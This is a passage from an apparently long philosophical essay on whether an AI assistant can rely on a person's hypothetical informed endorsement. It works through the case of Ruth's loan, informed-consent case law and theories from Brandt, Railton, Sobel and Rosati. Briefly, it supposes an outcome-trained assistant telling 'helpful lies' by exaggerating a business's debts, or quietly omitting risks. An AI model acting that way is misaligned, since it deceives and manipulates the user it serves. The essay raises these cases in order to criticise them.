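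4. Now change the goal from paperclips to helium, or to eating bricks. The same reasoning shows that these versions of B are self-ratifying too, although they lead to incompatible goals.
5. If passing the test gave p_B authority over p, it would give the same authority to the versions of p who want helium and bricks. None of them need care about p's friends.

Requiring people to approve of a procedure afterwards rules out some procedures, such as one that leaves them horrified at what happened to them. But it may also rule out good ones. Someone who learns a painful truth about their marriage may wish they had never found out, even though they now understand their life better. Approval afterwards may therefore not be necessary to make a procedure acceptable, and it is not enough on its own.

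The same problem can arise without brainwashing. After a month of her nephew's visits, Ruth might feel grateful to him for changing her mind about the loan. The assistant could learn little from her gratitude about whether the visits had improved her judgment, because the visits could have produced both the gratitude and the change of mind.

Asking for approval beforehand helps. In Christiano and colleagues' chain of delegates, each person chooses the next, and p would not choose a successor who had forgotten her friends in favour of paperclips. But p may not see every danger. She might agree to look at a pattern of pixels without realizing that it would change her values. Approval beforehand blocks the simple brainwashing case, but it brings back the problem that people can be wrong about how to reflect.

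A designer could add more checks, such as requiring ten copies of p to think about each step of her reasoning for a thousand years before accepting it. Carlsmith asks why not a hundred copies, or a billion years. Any check could contain a mistake that another check would catch, so there is no obvious place to stop. He concludes that hypothetical selves are possible advisers, and that the actual person has to decide how far to trust them.

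The regress is much less serious for someone who only wants advice than for someone who wants a procedure to define what is good. Ruth can stop after she has read the accounts and talked to her sister, because her judgment only needs to be better than it is now, not perfect.

### Can a hypothetical yes give permission?

Good advice from a hypothetical self is not permission. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made this point in the 1970s when he wrote that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". He was replying to John Rawls, who had defended principles of justice by arguing that people would agree to them if they did not know their own place in society.

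In an example from Dworkin, you own a painting and don't know that it is valuable. If someone had offered you $100 for it on Monday, you would have accepted. On Tuesday you learn what it is worth. It would clearly be unfair for a court to make you sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because you would have agreed on Monday.

The hypothetical seller in this example is ignorant, but full information would not solve the problem. Even if a fully informed version of you would have sold the painting at a fair price, a buyer would not be entitled to take it from your wall and leave the money on the table without asking, because you had a right to decide whether to sell.

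Dworkin thought that appealing to a hypothetical agreement could be a way of pointing to some other reason. Suppose poker players discover in the middle of a hand that a card is missing, and one of them says they would all have agreed beforehand to abandon the hand if this happened. According to Dworkin, this player is really saying that abandoning the hand is obviously fair. If so, fairness is the reason to abandon it, and the hypothetical agreement gives no further reason.

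Enoch criticized idealization but later defended a role for hypothetical consent. In his 2017 article on the subject, he distinguishes two concerns people have in mind when they talk about autonomy. Sovereignty is having the final say over what is yours to decide. Non-alienation is having what happens to you fit your deep commitments. Sovereignty requires an actual decision, but what happens to you can fit or violate your commitments even when you cannot decide anything.

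Suppose surgeons can treat an unconscious patient with or without donated blood, and the patient is a lifelong Jehovah's Witness who would refuse the blood. This hypothetical refusal matters because it reflects commitments the patient actually has. Dworkin objects that hypothetical contracts aren't binding, but the refusal can matter without being a contract. It is also compatible with *Why Idealize?*, which challenges theories on which idealized responses determine what is good or bad, because the claim here is not that the refusal makes the transfusion bad for the patient.

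Enoch's defence is much less useful to Ruth's assistant. Ruth is awake and the money is hers, so the assistant can respect her sovereignty by asking. Even for the unconscious patient, the hypothetical changes little about the patient's actual situation. The surgeons need to know what the patient would say if awake and asked, not what the patient would believe after a century of studying theology. If Ruth were unconscious and a payment for her care were due that day, the assistant would have a better case for acting on what she would say, but that case would not extend to a loan that could wait.

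### The case against aiming at preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan and co-authors, argues that an AI system should not aim at preferences at all, whether actual or hypothetical. It proposes that the system instead follow norms suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that the people it affects negotiate those norms. Financial advisers already have duties like this. They should warn a client about a risky loan and disclose any interest of their own in it, and they can do both without predicting what the client would endorse after long reflection.

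*Full-Stack Alignment*, a 2025 paper by Joe Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and others, argues for richer models of what people value. A list of preferences shows which option someone favours but not why, so a passing urge can look the same as a lasting commitment. Ruth might agree to the loan because she loves her nephew, because she thinks the business will succeed, or because she is afraid of a quarrel. An assistant that knew her reasons could see that she does not want to be guided by fear of a quarrel. It might then have to speculate much less about what a wiser Ruth would say.

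*Position* objects that even coherent preferences can damage a society. It proposes training AI systems to be competent within limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, while leaving many other choices about values open. Developers could measure accuracy by comparing a system's forecasts with what happens, instead of by whether users like its answers. The paper also considers asking people what they would prefer if one of their beliefs turned out to be false. It finds this better than ordinary feedback but insufficient, because people's existing beliefs can distort their answers and the system's accuracy would still depend on what people prefer.

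In this proposal, honesty is a fixed limit because an assistant trained only for good outcomes would learn to tell helpful lies. It might exaggerate the debts of the nephew's business to stop Ruth from making a bad loan. *Position* counts this as a violation even if Ruth ends up better off.

These proposals reduce the need for hypothetical endorsement but do not eliminate it. Even with accurate accounts, Ruth still has to decide how much risk to take for her nephew's sake. *Position* lets the user's goal determine which outcomes count as success, so if Ruth is unsure of her goal, someone still has to ask which version of her should settle it. The paper also defends its standards as what people aspire to "when reflecting on the AI they would actually want to encounter". This defense appeals to reflective endorsement, though of general standards rather than a particular loan.

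Negotiated norms face a similar difficulty, since the negotiators may be misinformed or under pressure. *Position* adds that people with harmful values could write those values into the norms. Role norms are probably most defensible as limits on what an assistant may do with its prediction of Ruth_C. Whatever it predicts, it should not lie to Ruth or move her money without authority.

### Candidate tests for an admissible condition

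A condition has a better claim to count for the actual person if it meets the following tests:

- It removes an error that the actual person would recognize as one. If Ruth sees the debts and says she had no idea, the assistant has corrected her by her own standards.
- It does not favour a particular answer in advance. Sobel (2017), in *How to be a Subjectivist*, calls this a procedural idealization, as opposed to a substantive one that requires the person to want whatever is worth wanting. The ice cream tasting is procedural because its organizers can run it without knowing which flavour will win.
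- It helps to reveal what the person really cares about. Sobel notes that someone could idealize you by asking what you want on Tuesdays, while wearing a hat or while on heroin. None of these conditions has an answer built in, but they seem arbitrary as ways of finding out what matters to you.
- The actual person would approve of it beforehand, when they understand what it would do to them. Approval afterwards is much weaker support, because the procedure may have produced it.
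- It changes no more than its purpose requires. A condition meant to justify acting without asking Ruth should stay closer to her as she is now than one meant to give evidence of her good.

Showing Ruth the accounts does well on all of these tests. Asking her without her nephew in the room also does well if she agrees that he makes it hard for her to think. Making Ruth_C care less about her family does badly, because Ruth would not regard her love for her nephew as an error, and removing it would almost guarantee that Ruth_C says no.

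These tests can conflict. Suppose Ruth wrongly believes that the business has no debts but refuses to look at the accounts, because checking up on her nephew would feel like an insult. She would recognize her mistake if she read them, but she does not approve of doing so. Sobel can still favour the informed answer, since he thinks people may be wrong about which procedure reveals what they care about. That seems right if the assistant is judging what is good for Ruth, but her refusal matters more if it is deciding what it may do with her money. It can tell her that the accounts contain something she would probably want to know, but it should not act as though she had read them.

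## How much information: the tests in informed-consent law

Once we decide that Ruth should see the accounts, we still have to decide how much of them she needs to see and what else she should hear about the loan. Courts have long faced this kind of question when patients sue doctors for not mentioning a risk that later came true. Judges have used three standards for what a doctor must disclose: what doctors customarily tell patients, what a reasonable patient would want to know, and what this particular patient would want to know.

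### From the doctor's custom to the patient's needs

*Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), decided by the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, concerned Jerry Canterbury, a 19-year-old FBI typist with pain between his shoulder blades. His surgeon, William Spence, recommended removing part of a vertebra. When Canterbury's mother asked whether the operation was serious, Spence said it was no more serious than any other. The day after surgery, Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and a few hours later he lost the use of his legs. He still needed crutches nine years later. Spence testified that about 1 percent of these operations lead to paralysis even without a fall. He thought telling patients this was bad practice because it might scare them out of surgery they needed.

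Most American courts at the time asked whether local doctors customarily disclosed such a risk. The D.C. Circuit rejected this test, partly because there may be no real custom, and doctors who testify to one may only be describing what they would do themselves. The judges objected mainly that the test lets doctors decide how much patients may know about a choice that belongs to the patients. But the court also refused to require "full" disclosure, since no doctor can discuss every remote risk and few patients need to hear them all.

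The judges required doctors to disclose material risks. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's situation, as far as the doctor knows or should know it, would probably give it weight in deciding whether to have the treatment. Doctors do not have to mention dangers that most people already know about, such as infection. The judges accepted that patients would be better off hearing whatever they personally would find significant, but thought it unfair to make doctors guess what that was.

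Sometimes the doctor doesn't have to guess. Maree Whitaker, the patient in the High Court of Australia's *Rogers v. Whitaker* (1992), had been almost blind in her right eye since an injury at age nine. Christopher Rogers, an eye surgeon, told her that an operation would improve the eye's appearance and probably restore some of its sight. He did not mention sympathetic ophthalmia, in which surgery on one eye leads to inflammation in the other. It occurred in about one in 14,000 such operations, and slightly more often after an injury like hers. Whitaker developed it, lost the sight in her left eye and gained none in her right.

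Before the operation, Whitaker questioned Rogers "incessantly" about complications and asked whether something could be put over her good eye to protect it. She never asked whether surgery on her right eye could harm her left, and some doctors testified that they would have mentioned the danger only if a patient asked that exact question. The judges found this view curious, since a patient would need medical knowledge to ask the question. They held that a risk is also material if the doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would probably give it weight. Whitaker won, even though the risk was far smaller than the one in Canterbury.

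The UK Supreme Court adopted the Australian test in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery was a small woman with diabetes, which tends to make babies larger. Her obstetrician, Dina McLellan, did not tell her that diabetic mothers have a 9 to 10 percent chance of shoulder dystocia, in which the baby's shoulders get stuck during birth. Montgomery had said more than once that she was worried about the baby's size. McLellan didn't mention the risk because she thought serious injury was very unlikely and believed most women who knew would ask for a caesarean, which she considered against their interests. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he was short of oxygen for up to 12 minutes and developed cerebral palsy.

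The Scottish courts had ruled against Montgomery after focusing on the chance of a serious injury to the baby. In cases of shoulder dystocia involving diabetic mothers, the risk of nerve damage to the baby's arm is about 0.2 percent, and the risk of cerebral palsy or death is below 0.1 percent. The UK Supreme Court focused on the 9 to 10 percent risk of shoulder dystocia itself, because it is an emergency that can injure and terrify the mother. Both sets of figures are accurate, but a woman told only that the risk of cerebral palsy or death is below 0.1 percent would hardly know what she might have to go through.

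The judges therefore held that whether a risk is material depends not only on its percentage but also on what the harm would do to the patient's life, how much she wants the benefits of the treatment, and what the alternatives are. Lady Hale, one of the judges, added that a woman may value natural birth enough to accept the extra risk, or may prefer to give it up to avoid that risk.

McLellan was probably right that the information would have changed many women's decisions, but that was a reason to disclose it. Doctors may withhold a risk if telling the patient would seriously damage her health, though not to prevent a choice they disagree with. Patients may also decline to hear about the risks. By this standard, Ruth's decision about the loan could still count even if she refused to discuss her nephew's accounts.

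A doctor can fail in this duty even when the consent is legally valid. The High Court of Australia explained that a patient's consent makes an operation lawful if she understands in broad terms what the surgeon will do, but she can still sue for negligence if the surgeon left out a material risk. Similarly, Ruth might understand the loan well enough to authorize it and still not know enough for her yes to be good evidence that the loan is good for her.

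### Which alternatives to mention

A patient who knows all the risks of one treatment may still choose badly if nobody tells her about another. In *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the UK Supreme Court considered the case of Neil McCulloch, who went into hospital twice with chest pains. His cardiologist did not mention anti-inflammatory drugs, because he was not in pain when she saw him and there was no clear diagnosis of pericarditis, an inflammation around the heart. He died the day after he went home. His family argued that the cardiologist should have told him about the drugs.

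The judges held that a doctor may leave out a treatment she considers unreasonable if a responsible body of medical opinion supports her. In their example, a condition has ten possible treatments and the doctor reasonably decides that only four are suitable. She must tell the patient about those four and their material risks, and about the option of no treatment if that is also reasonable. She does not have to mention the other six, even if other responsible doctors would recommend them.

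The family's lawyer argued that this undermined the patient's right to choose, because a doctor's view of what is suitable can include value judgments that the patient does not share. The UK Supreme Court replied that choosing suitable treatments takes medical skill, just as identifying their risks does. The judges also worried that doctors who feared being sued would describe every possible treatment, however inappropriate, and leave the patient more confused.

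This is a good reason to leave out fringe treatments, but a weaker reason to leave out a treatment that many competent doctors would recommend, because patients cannot ask about an option they have never heard of. The rule would also be hard to apply to Ruth's assistant, because no profession has an established view on how much an aunt should lend her nephew. The assistant would therefore have little basis for leaving out a smaller loan or a loan in instalments.

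### Would the patient have chosen differently?

To win damages, a patient usually has to prove that the doctor withheld a material risk and that she would have chosen differently if she had known about it. If she would have made the same choice anyway, the doctor's silence did not cause her injury. If p is the patient, x is the operation and C is hearing about the risk, the court has to decide whether p_C, the hypothetical patient who heard about the risk, would have agreed to x.

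This is a stricter test than materiality. A patient might think hard about a 1 percent risk of paralysis and have the operation anyway. The risk was still material because it deserved her attention. An assistant that showed Ruth only the facts likely to change her mind would therefore leave out much of what she is entitled to consider.

The D.C. Circuit asked what a prudent person in the patient's position would have decided, because it distrusted the patient's own account of what she would have done. By the time of the trial, she knows that the operation went wrong, and her answer is a guess about a decision she never faced. The judges did not want doctors to be at the mercy of a patient's "hindsight and bitterness". The patient may still testify, but her testimony is not decisive.

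The objective version makes hindsight less of a problem, but it can give the wrong answer for an unusual patient. The same judges said patients are free to decide about treatment for any reason that appeals to them. Yet a patient who would have refused a sensible operation because of an intense fear of paralysis could lose her case under this test, even if everyone who knew her agreed that she would have refused.

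British courts use a subjective version, in which the court considers what this patient would have done. In Montgomery's case, the trial judge thought hindsight had affected her evidence and did not accept that she would have chosen a caesarean. The UK Supreme Court found that she would have, relying mainly on McLellan's testimony that Montgomery would "no doubt" have asked for one. This was strong evidence because it came from the doctor whose conduct was on trial. Montgomery's worries before the birth, which hindsight could not have affected, also supported the Supreme Court's conclusion.

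The answer also depended on how the judges described C. The lower courts had asked how Montgomery would have reacted to a tiny risk of grave injury. The UK Supreme Court asked how she would have reacted to the much larger risk of shoulder dystocia, in a calm discussion with a doctor who did not press her to accept a recommendation. Similarly, hearing one sentence about the risks from her nephew and spending an afternoon with an independent accountant are different conditions for Ruth.

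Some patients cannot honestly say what they would have decided. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, considered such a patient in *Chester v. Afshar* (2004). Carole Chester had suffered from back pain for years and wanted to avoid surgery. She asked the neurosurgeon Fari Afshar about the risks, and by her account he replied that he had not crippled anybody yet. He did not warn her of a 1 to 2 percent risk of serious nerve damage. She had the operation three days later, and although Afshar performed it competently, it left her partially paralysed.

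The trial judge found that, with a proper warning, Chester would not have had surgery that Monday and would have looked for a second or third opinion. She never claimed that she would have refused for good, and the judge took this as a sign that she was truthful. Under the usual test, she would probably have lost the case without that claim, because the risk would have been the same on another day with another surgeon.

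Lord Hoffmann, who would have ruled against her, compared her argument to that of a gambler who loses when number 7 comes up at roulette, and complains that he would have come back the following week if the casino had told him the odds were 1 in 37. Number 7 probably would not have come up then, but the warning would not have improved his odds.

Chester won by three votes to two. Lord Hope, in the majority, accepted that she could not win under the usual rules of causation. But he pointed out that many patients would find the choice difficult and need time and advice, and that the usual test gives these patients no remedy even though they may need the warning most. Lord Steyn called the result a "narrow and modest departure" from the usual rules. Lord Hoffmann's objection seems right about what caused the injury, so the decision makes most sense as a way to protect the patient's right to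 choose.

A prediction about Ruth can have the same form as Chester's answer. If the assistant told her about the debts, she might want to wait and talk to her sister before deciding. A system that had to turn this into a yes or a no would lose the most useful part of the prediction, that she should not make the loan today.

### Being told and understanding

All these tests concern what a doctor tells a patient, but the patient may not understand it. The UK Supreme Court held that doctors must explain the choice in terms the patient can follow, and that they do not meet their duty by "bombarding the patient with technical information" or by routinely getting a signature on a consent form. Likewise, in preference learning, a record that Ruth opened a 60-page set of accounts would be poor evidence that she meets the condition "knows what is in the accounts".

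Trials of patient decision aids give some idea of how much a good explanation helps. As Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions about health* explains, these are pamphlets, videos or web pages that describe the options and help people think about what matters most to them. The latest review by Cochrane, an organization that pools the results of medical research, is *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024). It covers 209 randomized trials with 107,698 participants and compares decision aids with usual care, which sometimes included general information. It reports these effects:

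| Outcome | Effect of decision aids | Trials | Certainty of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the options | 11.9 points higher out of 100 | 107 | High |
| Accurate view of the risks | 94 percent more likely | 25 | High |
| Choice that fits the person's informed values | 75 percent more likely | 21 | Moderate |
| Regret about the decision | No clear difference | 22 | High |

The third result is the most relevant to hypothetical endorsement because it concerns what people chose as well as what they knew. It does not show how many people changed their minds, since some may only have understood better why they wanted what they would have chosen anyway. Decision aids also help people clarify their values, so the improvement may not come from information alone. The result for regret is a reason for caution about learning informed preferences from later complaints. People who used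 the aids knew more and probably made choices that fitted their values better, but a system that measured only regret would have missed the improvement.

The way someone presents a fact also matters. *Establishing the effectiveness of patient decision aids*, which describes an earlier version of the Cochrane review, reports that decision aids improved people's expectations more when they gave probabilities in numbers instead of words. But numbers can push people towards one answer. In a 1982 experiment, Barbara McNeil, Amos Tversky and colleagues asked patients, doctors and students to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Some read how many of 100 patients would survive each treatment, including 90 who would live through surgery. Others read how many would die, including 10 who would die during surgery or soon after. Of those who read about survival, 18 percent chose radiation,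 compared with 44 percent of those who read about deaths.

Both groups had the same facts, so "what she would choose if she knew the facts" may have no single answer. Ruth might approve the loan after reading that nine in ten similar businesses survive the year, and reject it after reading that one in ten fail. The assistant could ask her both ways. If her answers differ, she has not settled how much the risk matters to her, and the assistant should not pick whichever answer it prefers.

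### What is material to Ruth's loan

Materiality sets a standard for preference learning that people can often meet. Ruth_C knows and understands the facts that would probably matter to a reasonable person in her position, or to Ruth in particular, in deciding about this loan. She does not have to know everything relevant to her whole life, as she would under philosophers' full-information accounts. The assistant could often turn Ruth into Ruth_C by explaining a page of facts to her, and then it would not need to predict her answer.

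For Ruth's loan, the material facts would probably include:

- whether her remaining savings would cover her care if her nephew never repaid her
- how much the business already owes, and whether other lenders would get their money back before she did
- when her nephew has to repay the loan, at what interest, and what happens if he misses a payment
- whether he has repaid earlier loans from her or other relatives
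- what her other options are, such as lending $30,000 first and waiting to see how the business does

Other facts are material because of what Ruth cares about. If she keeps asking whether she could still afford to stay in her own home at 85, the assistant should tell her what help at home costs, even if she never asks how the loan would affect that. Similarly, Whitaker did not know the exact question to ask about her good eye. If Ruth cares more about her nephew than about the money, she may also want to know how a missed payment would affect their relationship, though she cannot learn that from the accounts.

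She does not need every invoice, the name of the firm's accounting software, or the history of small-business lending. The assistant can also leave out the general warning that businesses sometimes fail, just as a surgeon can leave out the general warning about infection, but it should tell her about any signs that this business is likely to fail.

The weakness of materiality is that someone else must judge what is relevant before Ruth knows what there is to choose from. The assistant needs some idea of what Ruth_C would care about to decide what to tell Ruth, and if that idea is wrong, Ruth's answers can seem to confirm it. If the assistant assumes that she cares only about financial returns, it may never mention how the loan could affect her family, and her answers will then seem to show that she considers only returns.

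McLellan's case shows that the person choosing the facts can also hide some because she understands their importance. Montgomery could at least bring her doctor before a court that judged relevance for itself, but Ruth may never find out what her assistant left out. The assistant could give her a short list of the subjects it omitted and let her ask about any of them. The list would make it harder for the assistant to hide a risk it knew about, though it would not reveal one the assistant had failed to notice.

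## Full information: the case for it and the objections

Full-information accounts are attractive partly because they seem to avoid relying on someone's judgment about which facts are material. If what is good for Ruth is what she would want if she knew everything relevant, nobody can steer her by leaving something out. Loughran, in *Three Rival Versions of Nonmoral Goodness*, traces the appeal of these accounts to the ideas that information generally improves people's choices and that whatever is good for a person must connect with something that can motivate that person. Most of the objections arise because someone who learns enough may no longer care about the things they cared about before.

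### Brandt's test for desires

The philosopher Richard Brandt worked out a precise version in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He called his procedure cognitive psychotherapy, though it is not a clinical treatment. As Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, the person confronts a desire with the relevant facts, repeatedly, vividly and at a suitable moment. A desire is rational if it would survive this process or be created by it, and irrational if it would disappear. Brandt then proposed that philosophers replace talk of what is good with talk of what people rationally desire.

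Brandt applied the test to things people want for their own sake. Ruth wants to make the loan to help her nephew, so learning that it would not help him would obviously weaken her desire to make it. Brandt made the bolder claim that facts can also change what she wants for its own sake, such as her nephew's approval.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Goodness and Rational Desire* (2008) explains two of Brandt's terms. The "available" facts are those that the science of the person's own time could in principle supply. The person considers these facts "vividly" when they are alert, get plenty of detail and do not doubt what they hear. Brandt also excluded anything that could carry someone else's values into the process, including the speaker's prestige, evaluative language, rewards, punishments and artificially induced relaxation. An assistant that followed these rules could show Ruth what happened to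 other people who lent money to relatives, but it could not call those lenders foolish.

The result depends on how the person would react to the facts, not on how they ought to react. Brandt accepted the odd consequence that a desire acquired early in life counts as rational if no fact would change it. Sennett's example is an alcoholic who goes on drinking after losing his family, his job and his friends. If he knows all this and still wants to drink, his desire passes the test. He may also want to stop, and that desire could pass too, so the test would not resolve his conflict. Sennett suggests a separate category, neither rational nor irrational, for desires that facts cannot change. That seems a better description of a craving, and it matters for Ruth because, if she still wants to lend after reading everything, the reason might be a firm commitment to her nephew or a lifelong habit of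 giving in.

Learning facts might also change people's desires in senseless ways. In the comments on *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), a philosophy blog post, the post's author imagines that learning all the facts about snails would somehow make people want to count blades of grass. A commenter replies that counting grass would then be in our interest, but that we have little reason to think our minds work like this. The commenter adds that informed people would also know how strangely they had acquired the desire, and might have other desires that overrode it.

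### Why Railton added an adviser

Giving someone information can change the very facts that made something good for them. Let x be an hour with an accountant who would explain the nephew's accounts to Ruth, and let C be knowing everything about the business. A simple informed-desire account then goes wrong as follows:

1. x is good for Ruth if and only if Ruth_C wants x for herself.
2. Ruth_C already understands the accounts, so she does not want an hour of explanation.
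3. Therefore, the hour would not be good for Ruth.

But the hour would be good for Ruth because she doesn't understand the accounts. Philosophers call this mistake the conditional fallacy, a name Robert Shope introduced in 1978. *Internalism, (Super)fragile Reasons, and the Conditional Fallacy* describes the reasons at risk of being missed as those a person has because he or she is not ideal. Anyone who needs a map or a second opinion has such reasons.

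Abilities gained through full information cause a similar problem. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, imagines an uneducated labourer whose informed self has learned mathematics and come to enjoy proving difficult theorems. The informed self's wish to tackle a hard problem is weak evidence of what would be good for the labourer.

In 1986, Peter Railton proposed treating the informed person as an adviser. He starts with an actual person, A, and gives A unlimited powers of thought and imagination. A also gains complete and vivid knowledge of A's own body, mind, history and circumstances, including the relevant laws of nature. The resulting person, A+, never makes a mistake about how to achieve a goal. Railton then asks what A+ would want A to want or pursue if A+ were in A's position. Using the notation from Ruth's case,

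x is good for p if and only if p_C would want p to want x

Ruth's ideal adviser does not need an accountant but can still want Ruth to see one. The labourer's adviser can enjoy theorems without recommending them.

The adviser still needs a standard for deciding what to want for the actual person. Shemmer points out that people often want things for others without having their good in mind. John may want his neighbour to clean their shared path more often just because he likes a clean path. Similarly, an informed Ruth might have become so interested in small businesses that she wants the actual Ruth to fund one. Railton could require the adviser to be benevolent, but that means wanting what is good for Ruth, and the account was meant to define what is good for her.

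Shemmer therefore considers requiring instead that the adviser be able to justify the advice, at least to somebody whom the actual person has good reason to trust. Suppose the adviser has gone through a religious conversion that the facts permitted but did not require. It may be unreasonable for the actual person to convert on the adviser's word, and in that case the adviser cannot justifiably want the person to convert. Shemmer concludes that, under this requirement, the adviser can recommend only what it could reliably explain, and that the account no longer matches our ordinary idea of well-being. The restriction suits a real assistant much better, because Ruth can check advice only if someone can explain it to her or to a person she trusts.

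### An adviser who would rather be dead

Railton's wording does not completely remove the conditional fallacy. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* reports a case from a class discussion. A's strongest desire is never to become less intelligent than he has been, and he would rather die than let that happen. Neither full information nor skill at achieving goals has to remove this desire, so A+ may share it. A+ is far more intelligent than A, so if he found himself in A's condition, he would have suffered the decline he dreads and would want to die. Railton's formula then implies that death is best for A, even though A has not declined.

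In the discussion, Liz Harman suggested treating the desire as one about A, so that A+ wants only to be no less intelligent than A is. The post's author prefers to ask A+ what he wants on the supposition that he is, and always has been, in A's condition. A+ can then use his own knowledge of logic to see that A would benefit from a logic course, without supposing that A already has that knowledge. Either approach seems to solve this case.

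A related worry arises however the question is worded. According to Gwern's summary of the debate, *Against utilitarianism*, Sobel suggested in 1994 that an adviser who knows far more than the actual person might despise that person's limits and wish them dead. An adviser who remembers thousands of more eventful lives might find Ruth's quiet evenings unbearable, though Ruth enjoys them. Gwern dismisses the suggestion because it attributes human feelings to an ideal system. That answers the worry for a machine built only to rank lives, but Railton's adviser is a version of the actual person, and its reactions matter because they are in some sense that person's own. If a designer removes its capacity for contempt or disappointment, it becomes less clear why its other wishes should count for Ruth.

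### The same fact in different forms

People take in facts through words, figures, pictures and imagination, and two accurate versions of a fact can move them differently. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of Good*, objects to Brandt on these grounds. The argument has roughly this form:

1. A fact can change a person's desires only if the person represents it in some way.
2. Different accurate representations of the same fact can produce different desires.
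3. The facts do not determine which representation to use.
4. Therefore, "what she would want if she knew all the facts" may have no single answer.

The earlier experiment with survival and death figures for lung cancer supports the second premise. Brandt's demand for vividness does not help us choose between representations. Ruth could vividly imagine leaving her home because her savings had run out, or her nephew telling his staff that the business had closed. Both scenes could accurately show what might happen, but they would push her toward opposite choices. Showing her both is fairer than showing her one, but someone still has to decide how long she spends on each.

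Velleman also argues that no actual person could know everything, so a fully informed person would need a substantially different mind. Many changes could make full information possible, and each might lead to different desires. Designers who choose one have to defend the choice without relying on the desires it produces.

### Comparing lives from the inside

Full-information accounts can also require a person to compare whole lives. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, calls the approach "unworkable". His argument runs roughly as follows:

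1. To compare two lives properly, the adviser must know what each would be like for the person living it.
2. Descriptions are not enough for some lives, so the adviser has to live them.
3. If the adviser lives them in series and remembers the earlier ones, those memories change what the later ones are like.
4. If the adviser forgets each life before starting the next, the comparison has to wait until the memories return. The adviser must then judge every life from a single point of view, which may prevent a full appreciation of some of them.
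5. Therefore, neither method gives a sound comparison.

An adviser who remembers forty careers cannot find out what it is like to live contentedly in one village, having known nothing else. Forgetting the careers would restore that innocence, but the adviser would lose it again by remembering them to compare the lives. In Loughran's starker example, a person who knows what deep compassion is like probably cannot, at the same time, be fully and vividly aware of what it is like to enjoy other people's suffering.

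Stephen Campbell, whose 2006 thesis Gwern summarizes, replies that we accept rough comparisons in ordinary life. Nobody can fully taste chocolate and strawberry ice cream at once, but people still know which they prefer. This reply works fairly well for judging which life feels better to the person living it, but less well for judging which life is better for Ruth, because a cruel person and a kind one could remember the same two lives perfectly and still rank them in opposite orders.

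Anton Tupa rejects the second premise in his 2006 thesis. He thinks someone could judge a life from facts stated in words, without taking up the viewpoint of the person living it. Ruth can know that she doesn't want to go bankrupt without experiencing it. But she might badly misjudge what living in a care home would be like, even after reading a brochure about it.

Gwern thinks Sobel's argument requires that the adviser never make a mistake, a standard no moral theory could meet. In the discussion under Gwern's summary, one reader points out that it is easy to judge a day with a good book better than a day of being beaten up by angry baboons. Another replies that easy cases do not show that anyone can judge all the hard ones. Sobel's objection is therefore a problem for an adviser who is supposed to rank every possible life, but not for most everyday comparisons.

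### When the informed person has a different character

Suppose a woman freely points out her friends' faults and does not notice how much this hurts them. Norlin (1995), in a review of Connie Rosati's article of the same year, uses this case to explain Rosati's first argument against ideal advisers:

1. What is good for a person must connect with what that person cares about.
2. To understand all her options, the woman's adviser must feel what her friends feel, which takes an empathy she lacks.
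3. An adviser with this empathy may care about different things.
4. The woman may therefore have no reason to care what the adviser wants for her.

Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate and learns that an imaginary chocolate-obsessed version of themselves would order the chocolate pie.

Rosati's second argument concerns the adviser's personality. The woman might go on paying little attention to others or live a life of sympathetic attention to them. Ordinarily, a person has to be a certain sort of person to appreciate either life fully. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to change character so easily that it would have no stable personality on which to base a preference between them. Norlin accepts that imagining such an adviser is difficult but does not think Rosati has shown that it is impossible.

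One reply is to count a person's ideals as part of what already motivates them. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, argues that a full-information account can then deal with questions about what kind of person to be. If the blunt woman wishes she were kinder, her empathetic adviser's advice reflects something she already cares about. But if she thinks tact is a form of dishonesty, the reply gives her no reason to listen to the adviser. Beaulieu also argues that the changes involved in becoming fully informed are beneficial. That may be true, but someone who defines a person's good by the adviser's wishes cannot assume from the start that these changes are good for the person.

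According to Shemmer, Rosati doubts how far her first argument goes. She allows that the adviser need not be the same person in the ordinary sense, as long as its point of view addresses the concerns that made the actual person seek advice. Ruth's concern is whether she can afford to help her nephew. An accountant's knowledge is relevant to that concern, but experience of a thousand other people's lives is less obviously so.

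Don Loeb turned the same tension into a dilemma in 1995. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, people find it plausible that a person's good depends both on their own desires and on the facts, including facts they could never take in. Brandt's test keeps the desires recognizably the person's own, but it leaves out facts that the science of the day could not discover. Suppose a popular tonic in 1900 slowly damaged the liver and no scientist of the time could have discovered this. A drinker's desire for the tonic could pass Brandt's test even though it was bad for them. Railton includes all the facts, but the desires that count are then those of someone with far greater mental powers, and it is harder to see why they should motivate the actual person.

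Loeb's dilemma is most serious for anyone who defines a person's good by informed desire. An assistant that instead treats Ruth's informed endorsement as evidence can compromise by giving her as much information as she can use while remaining recognizably herself, and looking elsewhere for evidence of dangers she could not understand.

### What full information would require of a mind

Loeb also objected that learning enough would take lifetimes, which is an understatement. If Ruth faces only 30 yes-or-no choices over the next ten years, she could combine them in 2^30 ways, or just over a billion. An adviser who lived through each ten-year version in turn would need nearly 11 billion years, even ignoring everything other people might do.

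To illustrate what literally full information would require, Carlsmith imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with an optimally designed brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe shows him an ideal world, in which light bounces between tiny mirror-like machines that are computing something humans have no concept of. Galaxy Joe says it is a bit like happiness and compares it to abstract jazz. When Carlsmith asks whether it is conscious, galaxy Joe's closest short answer is no. Carlsmith would rather create a world of happy puppies playing in the grass, but galaxy Joe warns him that this would be a ridiculously serious mistake.

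Carlsmith cannot tell whether galaxy Joe has discovered something precious or become an alien. Under Railton's account, galaxy Joe's advice would settle the matter if he reached it without error. Under Shemmer's stricter version, it would count as advice only if galaxy Joe could justify it to someone Carlsmith has reason to trust.

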